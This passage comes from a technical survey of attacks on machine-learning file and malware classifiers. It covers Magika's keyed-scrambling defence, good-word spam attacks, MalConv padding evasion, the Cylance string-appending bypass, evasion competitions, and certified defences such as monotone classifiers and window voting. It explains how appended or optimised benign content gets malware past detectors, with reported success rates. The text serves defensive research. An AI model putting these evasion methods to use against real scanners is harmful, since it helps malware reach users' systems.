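The defence Google deployed scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten rounds. The model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes.

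AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's input becomes 96 blocks. Identical blocks produce identical scrambled blocks, which leaves some patterns for the model to learn. One round of AES had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file. More rounds hid too many of these patterns and reduced accuracy significantly.

Keys are harder to cover than offsets because there are far more of them, and an attacker can learn much less about a model from one trained with a different key. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute models with different keys. Even with 50 changed bytes, only 20% of the attacks worked. Some of those successes may have been ordinary classifier errors on heavily altered files.

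| Defence | Effect on ordinary accuracy | Attacker with one substitute | Attacker with many substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Little | 35% success at 10 bytes | Close to a direct attack |
| Secret offsets | Little | Much reduced | Above 90% |
| Adversarial training, 10 bytes | 99% to 97% | Resists small changes only | Attacker can copy the training |
| Altered public model | Little | Reduced | Rises with more substitutes |
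| Keyed scrambling, one round | Little | Much reduced | 20% at 50 bytes |

The 20% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 90% at 13 bytes, because the attacker in the earlier test had the production model. Keyed scrambling doesn't protect the scanner if the key and the model leak. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can send Gmail many test files and learn from the responses. Changes that fool an unrelated model might fool the private one too.

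Fifty bytes is also not much of a limit. Most common file formats have room for more than a thousand harmless changes near the start, and Nasr and colleagues found that even random changes could cause errors if there were enough of them. They acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. The defence also only helps identify the file type, so a PDF scanner and a PDF reader can still parse the same file differently when both correctly treat it as a PDF.

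The public version has also changed since the study. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a release that recognises more than 200 file types, but it does not discuss resistance to attack.

### How an accuracy tool became a security control

Magika's developers never claimed it was secure against attackers. Fratantonio and colleagues warned in 2024 that small changes to a file might fool it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. They also excluded from their data any VirusTotal sample that an antivirus engine flagged as malicious, because such files were more likely to have disguised types. This was a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it meant the 99% score came from files that mostly weren't designed to deceive.

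Gmail added Magika alongside its older file identifiers because it was more accurate on many important types. For those types, Gmail then relied on Magika to route each file to the right specialized scanner. This made Magika part of the security boundary, because an attacker who could fool it no longer had to fool the specialized scanner. The same can happen in AI screening wherever a lightweight classifier decides which inputs reach a better one.

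Adding Magika may well have been the right decision anyway, because it sent millions more files to a suitable scanner each day. A more cautious design would let a new identifier add scanners but never remove one. If the old tool identified a file as a PDF and Magika identified it as a Word document, Gmail would run both the PDF and Word scanners. An attacker would then have to fool both identifiers, which is harder but possible. Nasr and colleagues did it in their Gmail test.

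Running both scanners takes more computation, and how much more depends on how often the identifiers disagree about ordinary files. If they disagreed on 1% of files, a hundred billion attachments would need a billion extra scans.

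## Appended benign content against learned malware classifiers

A malware classifier can identify a file's type correctly, read every byte and still pass malware because someone has added harmless content to the end. The classifiers in this section learn which features distinguish malicious files from harmless ones by training on many examples of both. An attacker can then copy features that indicate harmlessness into a malicious file.

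Appended benign content is padding that comes from harmless files or resembles them. The attacker wants the classifier to read this padding, so its content matters, and a few kilobytes can be enough. Emotet's padded files, by contrast, evaded scanners by being too big, so their padding could be anything, including zeros.

A program with appended bytes runs as before because Windows ignores anything after the last section. A classifier that works from the whole file reads those bytes too, so they can change its verdict.

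Trimming the file would remove only what comes after the last section, so it would miss harmless-looking material that attackers put inside the program.

### Good words in spam

Spam filters had this problem before malware classifiers did. Many filters of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if more common in legitimate email. They added up the weights and compared the total with a threshold.

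Suppose the threshold is 1 and a spam message scores 2. The spammer adds 30 words that each have a weight of −0.04. The new total is 2 − (30 × 0.04) = 0.8, and the message passes. The words that made it look like spam are still there, and their weights have not changed.

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested two statistical filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam past either one by adding 150 words or fewer, and a spammer who could send the filter test messages needed at most 30. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

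The more accurate filter was easier to fool for an attacker who could test it. It missed 31% less spam than the other at the same false alarm rate, but it gave some words much larger negative weights. Nine well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for the less accurate filter. Finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages for each filter. When Lowd and Meek retrained the more accurate filter to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than the other.

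The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. In what they called preliminary experiments, they added padded spam to the training data, and both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The defence depends on operators retraining their filters faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped was possible.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, added 500 good words to half of the spam in their test set. A standard filter's recall across all the spam, padded and unpadded, fell from 98.6% to 56.7%. If the filter still caught 98.6% of the unpadded messages, it caught only about 15% of the padded ones.

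They had more success with a filter that sorted each message's words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, and flagged the message if any group looked like spam. Its recall fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%. It did much worse against an attacker with perfect knowledge of its training data, though still far better than the ordinary filters.

A filter that ignored legitimate words entirely was immune to the attack, but its recall was at most 72.3%, even on ordinary spam, because legitimate words are useful evidence. Monotone malware classifiers, covered in the next section, have a similar trade-off.

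### How MalConv reaches a verdict

MalConv, the neural network mentioned at the start, is more complicated than a list of word weights but has a related weakness. Raff, Barker and colleagues designed it to learn directly from a program's bytes (*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*), so they would not have to choose features by hand or parse malicious files, which often break the rules of their format.

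MalConv reads only the first 2 MB of a file and pads shorter files to that length with a special marker. It then converts each byte into eight numbers, called an embedding, whose values it learns during training. Using the byte's own value would be misleading, since bytes with close values, such as 65 and 66, needn't have similar meanings.

MalConv divides the file into windows of 500 bytes, about 4,200 for a 2 MB file, and applies 128 filters to each window. Each filter has learned a pattern and produces a higher number when a window matches it more closely. MalConv keeps only the highest number each filter produces in the file, a step called maximum pooling. The final layers combine those 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malware, so at most 128 windows directly affect the verdict.

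Raff and colleagues also tried averaging each filter's responses over the file, but this worked less well because a telling feature may occur only once in a program, and averaging dilutes it. Taking the maximum largely prevents this dilution. It also lets MalConv detect a feature anywhere in the file, which is useful because a programmer can rearrange the parts of a Windows program in almost any order. The drawback is that MalConv can also detect features in data added after the program's end.

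Suppose MalConv had only two filters. Filter A responds to a pattern common in malware, and filter B to one common in commercial software. The final layer calculates 2A − 1.5B and flags the file if the result is above 1.

| Material | Highest A | Highest B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, flagged |
| Appended window by itself | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 − 1.35 = −1.15, passes |
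| Malware with the appended window | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 − 1.35 = 0.45, passes |

Filter A still gives the malicious pattern 0.9. For filter B, the appended window's 0.9 replaces the original program's 0.2, which is enough to offset the evidence from A. A real network combines its filters in a more complicated way, but the added bytes can change its classification for the same reason.

The maximum rule for long documents, described earlier, doesn't have this weakness, because adding a window can't lower the highest harm score. But MalConv takes its maximum before it computes a harm score.

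MalConv was a research model. After training on 400,000 files, it was 88% to 90% accurate on two test sets, with malicious and harmless files weighted equally. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) found that a model built from decision trees, using default settings, outperformed MalConv. MalConv became a common target partly because its design was public and it read raw bytes, which made attacks easy to study.

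Raff and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could change one byte to defeat an older method based on exact byte sequences. They expected MalConv to be considerably harder to evade.

### How well appended bytes worked

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues reported the first byte-level attack on MalConv. They had full access to their copy of the model, so they could calculate which added bytes would make a file look most harmless. With up to 10,000 such bytes, 60% of 200 malicious programs evaded detection. The padding amounted to less than 1% of the model's input, and random bytes had little effect.

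Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained their model on a much smaller scale than the original, using half of their 13,195 programs and lowering the input limit from 2 MB to 1 MB. Its recall averaged 85% but varied widely with how they divided the data. They acknowledged that the small dataset and lower limit might have made evasion easier. They also noted that a defender could notice appended data just by checking the section table.

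Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, tested whether such attacks work on a model with far more training data. They trained MalConv on 12.5 million programs and compared it with a public version trained on 900,000 and a small one trained on about 8,600. For each model, they picked 400 malicious programs that it detected and added up to 10,000 bytes to each in three ways.

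| Training programs | Random bytes | Bytes copied from harmless programs | Optimised bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,600 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

Each percentage is the share of programs that evaded detection with 10,000 added bytes. If the experiment had tested only the small model, copied bytes would have seemed nine times as effective as they were against the largest model, and optimised bytes would have seemed almost useless.

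Suciu and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training files that don't apply to other files. The small model was 73% accurate on their full test set, compared with 89% for the largest. The small model had probably memorised particular byte sequences from a few thousand harmless programs, so malware containing copies of those sequences sometimes evaded it.

Their explanation for the optimised bytes is more speculative. The method calculated all the changes in one step, and they suggest that a model trained on more data learns more about how bytes fit together, which makes that single calculation a better guide for the attacker. If so, a better model can be easier to attack by this method, much as the more accurate spam filter was.

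Suciu and colleagues also tried to reproduce Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack, and none of the altered programs evaded detection. However, they filled the unused input with a special marker, as the original MalConv does, while Kolosnjaji and colleagues used zeros, which are also ordinary bytes. The 60% result is best read as a finding about one small model, though the failed reproduction doesn't prove it wrong. The 71% result is much better evidence that a well-trained MalConv was vulnerable.

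Even the 71% figure applies only to attackers with full access to the model. Altered programs that fooled one of Suciu and colleagues' models almost never fooled another, with at most 2 of 400 doing so in any test. This may understate the risk, because Suciu and colleagues tried only one source model at a time. Against Gmail's file identifier, attackers who trained many substitute models did much better than those who trained one.

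The attack would not have worked on 13% of a sample of 200 malicious programs, because they were already larger than MalConv's 2 MB limit and it would have discarded anything added to the end. The limit is a weak defence, though, because MalConv would also discard any malicious code beyond it.

Suciu and colleagues then changed bytes in unused gaps inside the programs, keeping each program's length the same. Up to 28% of programs evaded the largest model this way, and the attack changed far fewer bytes than the appending attack needed for its best results.

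The highest success rate comes from Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers*. They used the same optimisation method but repeated the calculation ten times for each file. Adding bytes equal to 1% of a file's size was enough to evade detection in 94.3% of cases.

The attackers drew 200 malicious programs at random, but only 123 had room for extra bytes because the model's input limit was just 250 KB, an eighth of the original MalConv's. Of those 123, 116 evaded detection, which gives the 94.3% evasion rate, or 58% of all 200 programs. The attackers again had full access to the model, which was trained on just 13,040 files.

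This result makes it harder to generalise about small datasets. Suciu and colleagues' small model resisted optimised bytes almost completely, but Saha and colleagues' model, trained on only about 50% more files, did not. The repeated calculation may explain much of the difference, as Suciu and colleagues had predicted it would help the attack. The input limits and the sources of the files also differed. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack on an unusual model, and a developer shouldn't take it as evidence of safety without trying stronger attacks.

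Saha and colleagues also made a single piece of padding that an attacker could reuse on any program. It worked on 24 of 30 programs that were not used to make it. Reusable padding takes attackers less work but is easier to block, since a defender who obtains a copy can search for it.

### The Cylance case

In these experiments, bytes copied from harmless programs did poorly against well-trained models, and successful attacks had to be calculated for the particular model. In July 2019, researchers showed that copied material could defeat a commercial product.

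CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network. It parsed each program into about 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in the file, whereas MalConv reads raw bytes. Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, studied the product's model and found that it was strongly biased towards one harmless program. Appending strings from that program to malware could change the verdict from malicious to harmless.

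Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that altering one well-known hacking tool raised its Cylance score from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless. Skylight also ran several altered files on computers protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

Cylance's own estimate of the success rate was much lower than Skylight's.

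| Source of the figure | Files tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight, leading malware of May 2019 | 10 | 100% |
| Skylight, larger sample | 384 | Over 83% |
| Skylight, larger sample with more material added | 384 | 88.54% |
| CERT/CC's summary of the reported results | Not stated | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests | Not stated | 50% |

The "over 83%" comes from Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass*, and the last two figures come from the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT/CC doesn't explain how Cylance arrived at 50%, so the company may have used different files or counted success differently. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. If three malicious programs each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, an attacker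 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without telling Cylance first. Its chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told SearchSecurity that Skylight didn't regard the method as a software vulnerability (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said it had fixed its cloud-based scoring and would update customers' computers within days. It denied Skylight's claim that the bypass was universal and said it worked on one component in certain circumstances.

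One of Cylance's three repairs added checks to the parser to detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score. In the notation above, this changes g. The checks can stop the strings Skylight used, but any tampering they don't detect will still get through.

The company also changed the model to detect when some features had become "proportionally overweight", which presumably means they influenced the verdict too much. In the toy calculation, this would be like limiting how much filter B could subtract. An attacker might respond by spreading the harmless evidence across more features. Finally, Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. This is the most direct repair, but the model loses any ordinary accuracy those features provided. CERT/CC's notice gives no recall or false alarm rate for the repaired model.

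CERT/CC expected the repairs to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". This prediction was reasonable, but it was based on attacks against similar neural networks that recognise faces and guide cars, not on a test of the repaired product. CERT/CC also said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

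Ashkenazy also doubted that a quick fix would be enough. Cylance could easily block the published strings, he said, but removing the bias would mean choosing new features, relying much less on strings, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. In an update that September, seven weeks after publishing the method, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had said the enterprise edition was fixed, but Skylight couldn't check.

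CERT/CC advised developers to keep using signatures and handwritten rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with public attack tools. It told customers to add another layer of detection, such as a mail or web scanner, because it was unclear whether the patch covered similar attacks. Skylight also favoured combining machine learning with older methods, though a combined product loses part of the appeal of a purely learned one, which needs few updates.

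### The evasion competitions

The Cylance case involved one product, but public competitions that began the next month tested a wider range of models and attackers. The security company Endgame ran the first with the testing firm MRG Effitas and the sandbox maker VMRay. According to Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants had to alter 50 malicious programs so that they evaded three public models but still worked.

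In the contest described in MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, entrants tried to get 50 programs past three models: MalConv, a version of MalConv restricted to evidence of harm, and a decision-tree model trained on features from the EMBER dataset. About 70 people registered, and 11 got a program past at least one model. Two earned the maximum of 150 points by getting all 50 programs past all three.

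Endgame warned that none of the models was fit for production. It had set their thresholds low enough to detect all 50 original programs. As a result, the two MalConv models flagged more than half of harmless files, while the decision-tree model flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000. The models also lacked the lists of known good and bad files that products normally use. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks succeed against products, but it showed that a very sensitive threshold wasn't enough to protect these models.

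Contestants appended data, added new sections or compressed the programs. Appended data evaded some of the models but not all. MRG Effitas found that it rarely evaded conventional antivirus scanners, which usually still detected the malware by its signature. A signature matches particular content, so harmless content elsewhere in the file doesn't affect the match. Adding whole sections from harmless programs was more effective and could also evade some commercial machine-learning products.

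In 2020 the organisers kept two of the three models secret and invited people to submit defences. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that about 60 people registered and five got past at least one model. The winning attackers got past all three, but one of the two secret models was a defence they had submitted themselves.

One of the organisers uploaded ten of the original programs to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of the scanners detected them, compared with 62% for the winners' altered versions. Most of that change can't be attributed to appended benign content, because the winners had also encoded the malware. When the organiser added only sections of meaningless data to the originals, detection fell to 65%. Random bytes had not worked against MalConv, so some commercial scanners must have reacted to something else,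 perhaps the changed structure of the file. Ten programs are too few for a reliable estimate, and scanners on VirusTotal can behave differently from the full products.

The third competition, in 2021, added phishing filters to the targets, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*.

The organisers received only two valid defences in 2020, which they attributed to the difficulty of building a complete malware detector. A team at the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany submitted the winning defence. Its paper, *Against All Odds* (2020), credits the result to several defences working together. The system combined different types of classifier, kept track of earlier inputs, and tried to narrow the gap between the features a classifier reads and what the program uses.

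## Defences for malware classifiers and what they guarantee

Gmail's keyed scrambling makes it hard for an attacker to find a change that evades detection, but such changes still exist. Certified robustness is a stronger guarantee because it proves that a stated class of changes, such as adding up to 10,000 bytes, can't alter the verdict on a given file, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. The proof doesn't cover changes outside that class, and most of the methods below lose some accuracy on ordinary files in exchange for it.

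### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier's harm score cannot fall when someone adds features to a file. Let x be the set of features in a file and f(x) its score. The condition is:

if x′ contains every feature of x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

Suppose the classifier flags any file that scores at least t. The proof that added content can't clear a flagged file takes two lines:

1. The classifier flagged the original file, so f(x) ≥ t.
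2. The padded file x′ still contains every feature of x, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, and the classifier flags it too.

This guarantee holds for any amount of padding. It doesn't cover changes that remove features, and it doesn't help with malware the classifier already missed.

The simplest way to build such a classifier is to allow no negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) did this in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. In the last section's toy network, which scored files as 2A − 1.5B, the second term would disappear, and appended content could no longer offset the evidence from filter A.

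Researchers trained ordinary and non-negative versions of MalConv and of a simpler classifier, which looked for common six-byte sequences, on 2 million files. They added an unused section of optimised bytes to 1,000 malicious programs. Of these, 95.4% evaded the ordinary MalConv and 0.6% evaded the non-negative one. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences got every file past the ordinary version of the simpler classifier and none past the non-negative version.

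In theory the 0.6% should have been zero, but the malicious training files were smaller on average than the harmless ones. They therefore contained more of the special marker that fills MalConv's unused input, and the network learned to treat it as slight evidence of harm. Padding a file left fewer markers, which removed some of that evidence, so x′ no longer contained everything in x. Random bytes worked as well as optimised ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the marker's embedding to zero so that it can't count as evidence.

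The guarantee can also fail if a network produces separate "harmful" and "harmless" scores and compares them. Even without negative weights, added content can raise the "harmless" score. Fleshman and colleagues used a single output instead. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that the non-negative MalConv in the first evasion competition had the faulty two-score design. Its defeat there is therefore poor evidence against non-negative networks.

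The cost in accuracy was substantial, even without an attack:

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Recall, ordinary | Recall, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

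The malware classifiers lost mostly recall, because some malicious files contain too little evidence of harm for it to be conclusive. But seven well-chosen words got every spam message past one of the two ordinary spam filters, and four were enough for the other.

### Features that attackers can only increase

A monotone classifier offers little protection if attackers can easily remove the features it relies on. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) kept 8 of 13 feature categories from an earlier classifier, some only in part. They kept the list of libraries a program imports, because an attacker can easily add an unused import but may have to rewrite code to remove a real one. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can change at will.

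Incer and colleagues had to redefine some of the features they kept. A Microsoft signature suggests that a program is harmless. An attacker can remove a signature but would struggle to obtain one, so the classifier records "not signed by Microsoft", which an attacker can only switch on. Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. If each packer had its own feature, an attacker could switch that feature off by using a different packer, so the classifier records only whether a program uses any packer.

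Their data came from 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained on earlier scans and tested on later ones. The monotone classifier's recall averaged 62% at a 1.0% false alarm rate, compared with 75% at 0.9% for an ordinary classifier using all the features.

They recovered most of the loss by running the monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one and flagging a file if either one did. One such pair caught 73% of the malware at a 1% false alarm rate. The monotone classifier caught 56%, and an attacker could not get those files cleared by adding content. The ordinary classifier caught another 17%, which an attacker could still disguise.

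Microsoft put monotone classifiers into its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing this work. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary classifiers, so Microsoft runs both. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone classifiers blocks malware that nothing else catches. However, Microsoft combines its classifiers with a "stacked" ensemble, which learns how much weight to give each one, rather than a plain "or". A low score from an ordinary classifier could in principle outweigh a high one from a monotone classifier, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over to the final verdict.

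Microsoft also describes attackers who posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates. Most of these certificates would not have worked against Incer and colleagues' classifier, which trusted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. A stolen key from one of those signers would break the assumption that their signatures can be trusted. Microsoft's monotone models avoid the problem by ignoring certificates.

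### The 2025 "robust by design" work

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) splits the guarantee into two conditions. The changes available to the attacker must never lower the value of any feature, and the classifier must be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the malware score. If both conditions hold, no sequence of those changes can get a flagged file past the classifier.

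Many standard features fail the first condition. A byte histogram, for example, records the proportion of a file that each byte value makes up. If 10% of a file's bytes have a certain value, an attacker can cut that proportion to 5% by adding enough other bytes to double the file's length, without removing anything.

The effect appeared in experiments that ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious files. The monotone constraint did not help with the widely used EMBER features, which include histograms. At least one attack worked on 25% of files against ordinary decision trees and 26.5% against monotone ones.

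No attack worked against monotone trees that used 40 hand-picked features. But these trees had an AUC of only 76.2%, compared with 97.5% for ordinary trees with EMBER features. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Gimenez and colleagues preferred an ordinary random forest, another decision-tree model, with the same 40 features. It had an AUC of 94.6% and attacks succeeded on only 1.5% of files, but it has no proven guarantee against attacks. Each attack had only 60 seconds per file, so an attacker with more time might succeed more often.

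They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. This is of limited help in building a detector, because a robust detector's own verdict counts as a suitable feature. By definition, no allowed change can turn that verdict from "harmful" to "harmless". It is still hard to find suitable features without already having a robust detector.

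Their system ERDALT tries to learn them from 1,033 examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one function for opening files with an equivalent one. The count of either function can fall, but the sum of the two counts can't, so ERDALT can use the sum. It reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted every attack on 96% of files. The proof applies only if the training examples include every kind of change an attacker can make, which nobody can check in practice.

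### Counting the votes that padding can change

Monotone classifiers ignore evidence that a file is harmless. Another approach uses that evidence but limits how much any one part of the file can affect the verdict. Saha and colleagues cut a file into windows, classified each window separately and took a majority vote, a method they later called DRSM (de-randomised smoothing). Similar defences sample random pieces of an input, but DRSM checks every window, so its guarantee is exact.

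Let each window be w bytes long, and suppose an attacker overwrites an unbroken patch of p bytes. If the patch starts at the edge of a window, it touches at most p/w windows, rounded up. If it starts partway through, it may touch one more. The most votes it can change is therefore:

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Each vote that changes from "harmful" to "harmless" reduces the lead for "harmful" by two. If at most Δ votes can change and ties count as harmful, a lead of at least 2Δ guarantees that the verdict stays "harmful".

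Gibert and colleagues extended this to added content. A new window can vote "harmless" but doesn't change an existing vote, so it reduces the lead by only one. But inserting even one byte near the start of a file would shift the contents of every later window. Their preprocessing therefore pads each section with zeros to a window boundary, so that added content gets its own windows and a lead of Δ is enough.

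A malicious file of 51,200 bytes divides into 100 windows of 512 bytes. If the classifier labels 80 windows "harmful" and 20 "harmless", "harmful" leads by 60 votes.

- For overwritten bytes, 2Δ can be at most 60, so Δ can be at most 30. The certificate covers a patch of up to 29 × 512 = 14,848 bytes.
- For added bytes, Δ can be at most 60. The certificate covers up to 59 × 512 = 30,208 bytes. In the worst case all 59 new windows vote "harmless", and the file is still flagged by 80 votes to 79.

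The lead can't be larger than the number of windows in the original file. Even if all 100 windows were classified as "harmful", the certificate would stop holding before the padding reached the file's own length. Emotet's operators added padding almost 900 times the size of their malware, far more than the certificate could cover.

Gibert and colleagues measured this on programs of up to 1 MB from a public dataset called BODMAS. Certified accuracy is the share of files that the classifier labels correctly and has a valid certificate for. With MalConv and 512-byte windows, certified accuracy was 95% when the added content equalled 10% of the file's size, 86% at 50%, 43% at 90% and zero at 100%. Accuracy on unaltered files was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for an undefended MalConv.

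Small files get little protection because they produce few votes. A 10,000-byte file has only three windows of 4,096 bytes, so a short patch across one boundary could change two of the three votes and reverse the verdict. Smaller windows help, but the classifier then has fewer bytes to base each vote on.

Saha and colleagues' early version, with 10,000-byte windows, was 99.4% accurate on unaltered files and had a certified accuracy of 62%. Padding optimised for individual files still evaded it 59% of the time, compared with 94% for the undefended model.

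A designer can extend the guarantee by requiring less than a majority to flag a file. Suppose the screen flags a file when at least a share t of its windows vote "harmful". A file with m such votes among n windows stays flagged until the attacker adds more than m/t − n windows. In the example, lowering t from 50% to 25% raises the limit from 60 windows to 220. It also makes false alarms more likely, because half as many mistaken votes are enough to flag a harmless file.

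### Deleting bytes at random

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a vote. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) alters the copies by deleting random bytes. An earlier method replaces random bytes with a blank marker.

Suppose each byte is deleted with probability q, and a share s of the resulting copies get a "harmful" vote. If an attacker adds r bytes, all of them are deleted with probability qʳ, leaving an ordinary random copy of the original file. The new share of "harmful" votes must therefore be at least qʳ × s. If q is 99.5%, s is 98% and r is 128, this is 0.526 × 0.98, or about 52%, so the verdict stands. With 200 added bytes, the bound is only 36%, which is too low to guarantee the verdict.

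For any mixture of r added, deleted or replaced bytes, the bound is s − 1 + qʳ. The software has to estimate s from a sample, so the certificate holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

Deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy on one dataset only from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certificate covered 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file. Raising the deletion rate to 99.9% extended it to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. On a second dataset, accuracy was 86.9% and the median certificate covered 68 bytes.

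Huang and colleagues object that window voting assumes a single patch, whereas many published attacks change a file in several places. A hundred one-byte edits could touch all 100 windows in the earlier example. The guarantee from random deletion at 99.5% would cover those edits if at least 90% of the copies voted "harmful". Gibert and colleagues reply that real attacks often use thousands of bytes, far more than these certificates cover. They tested 500 malicious files with up to 10,000 bytes added or placed in unused gaps. Recall fell from 97.8% to 73.8% for MalConv with random deletion, but only from 96.8% to 95.8% with window voting.

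Both objections are sound, and they leave a designer with a choice between the guarantees:

| Defence | Changes covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone classifier | Added features | None, if attackers can't reduce existing features |
| Window voting | A patch or added block | Less than the original file's length for added content |
| Random deletion | Byte edits anywhere | Median of 137 bytes in the best trade-off tested |

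### A 2026 certificate for features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised smoothing to EMBER features instead of bytes. The researchers collected 26,452 malicious programs and a similar number of harmless ones, then trained a decision-tree model on copies of their features with some groups removed and random noise added to others. At test time, the model classifies 50 such copies for each file and combines the results by vote.

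The smoothed model was 99.81% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 99.75% for the undefended model. The reported figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.25%. Giri and colleagues give no timings, but each verdict takes 50 classifications.

To test real changes, they used PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions without changing what it does. The undefended model still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, which doesn't support their conclusion that such rewriting significantly degrades ordinary classifiers. The undefended model's recall fell to 84% only when they also corrupted 40% of the feature groups directly, which an attacker may not be able to do while keeping the program working. The smoothed model's recall stayed at 99.6%.

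The certificate is doubtful because it uses a formula derived for random noise on every input, while Giri and colleagues add noise to only a tenth of the features they keep and don't show that the formula still applies. Even if it does, their worked example certifies a distance of about 0.23 between two lists of features, which is less than the distance of 1 caused by adding a single item to a raw count.

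### EXE-Bench

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 malware detectors under the same conditions. They trained and tested the detectors on about 750,000 files from 2017 or earlier, and used later files to see how well the detectors' performance held up over time. For the attacks, they altered 5,000 unpacked malicious programs by rewriting headers, inserting content before the first section or adding sections from harmless programs. Some attacks added several megabytes.

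The table gives results for seven detectors. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The robustness score, which is at most 1, reflects how much altered malware a detector caught across attacks of increasing size. The times are for an ordinary processor and were calculated from the benchmark's speed scores.

| Detector | F1, unaltered files | Robustness | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|
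| Decision trees, EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn, a network reading 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn with window voting | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| BBDnn with random deletion | 0.98 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv with window voting | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MalConv with random deletion | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.7 |

For both networks, adding a certified defence made the robustness score worse. Ponte and colleagues suspect that sections from harmless programs added many windows that voted "harmless", which is the dilution problem again. Many of the attacks made far larger changes than the certificates cover, so the results don't contradict the certificates, but they do show that a certificate may be a poor guide to robustness against attacks outside its limits.

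Part of BBDnn's apparent strength may come from reading only the first 100 KB of each file, which excluded much of the added content. Truncation is a weak defence for the same reason that MalConv's 2 MB limit is.

Ponte and colleagues lacked the resources to attack the certified models directly, so they reused files optimised against other detectors. This probably made the certified models look stronger than they are. The benchmark also included no monotone classifiers, so it doesn't show how those compare with the certified models.

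### False alarms in production

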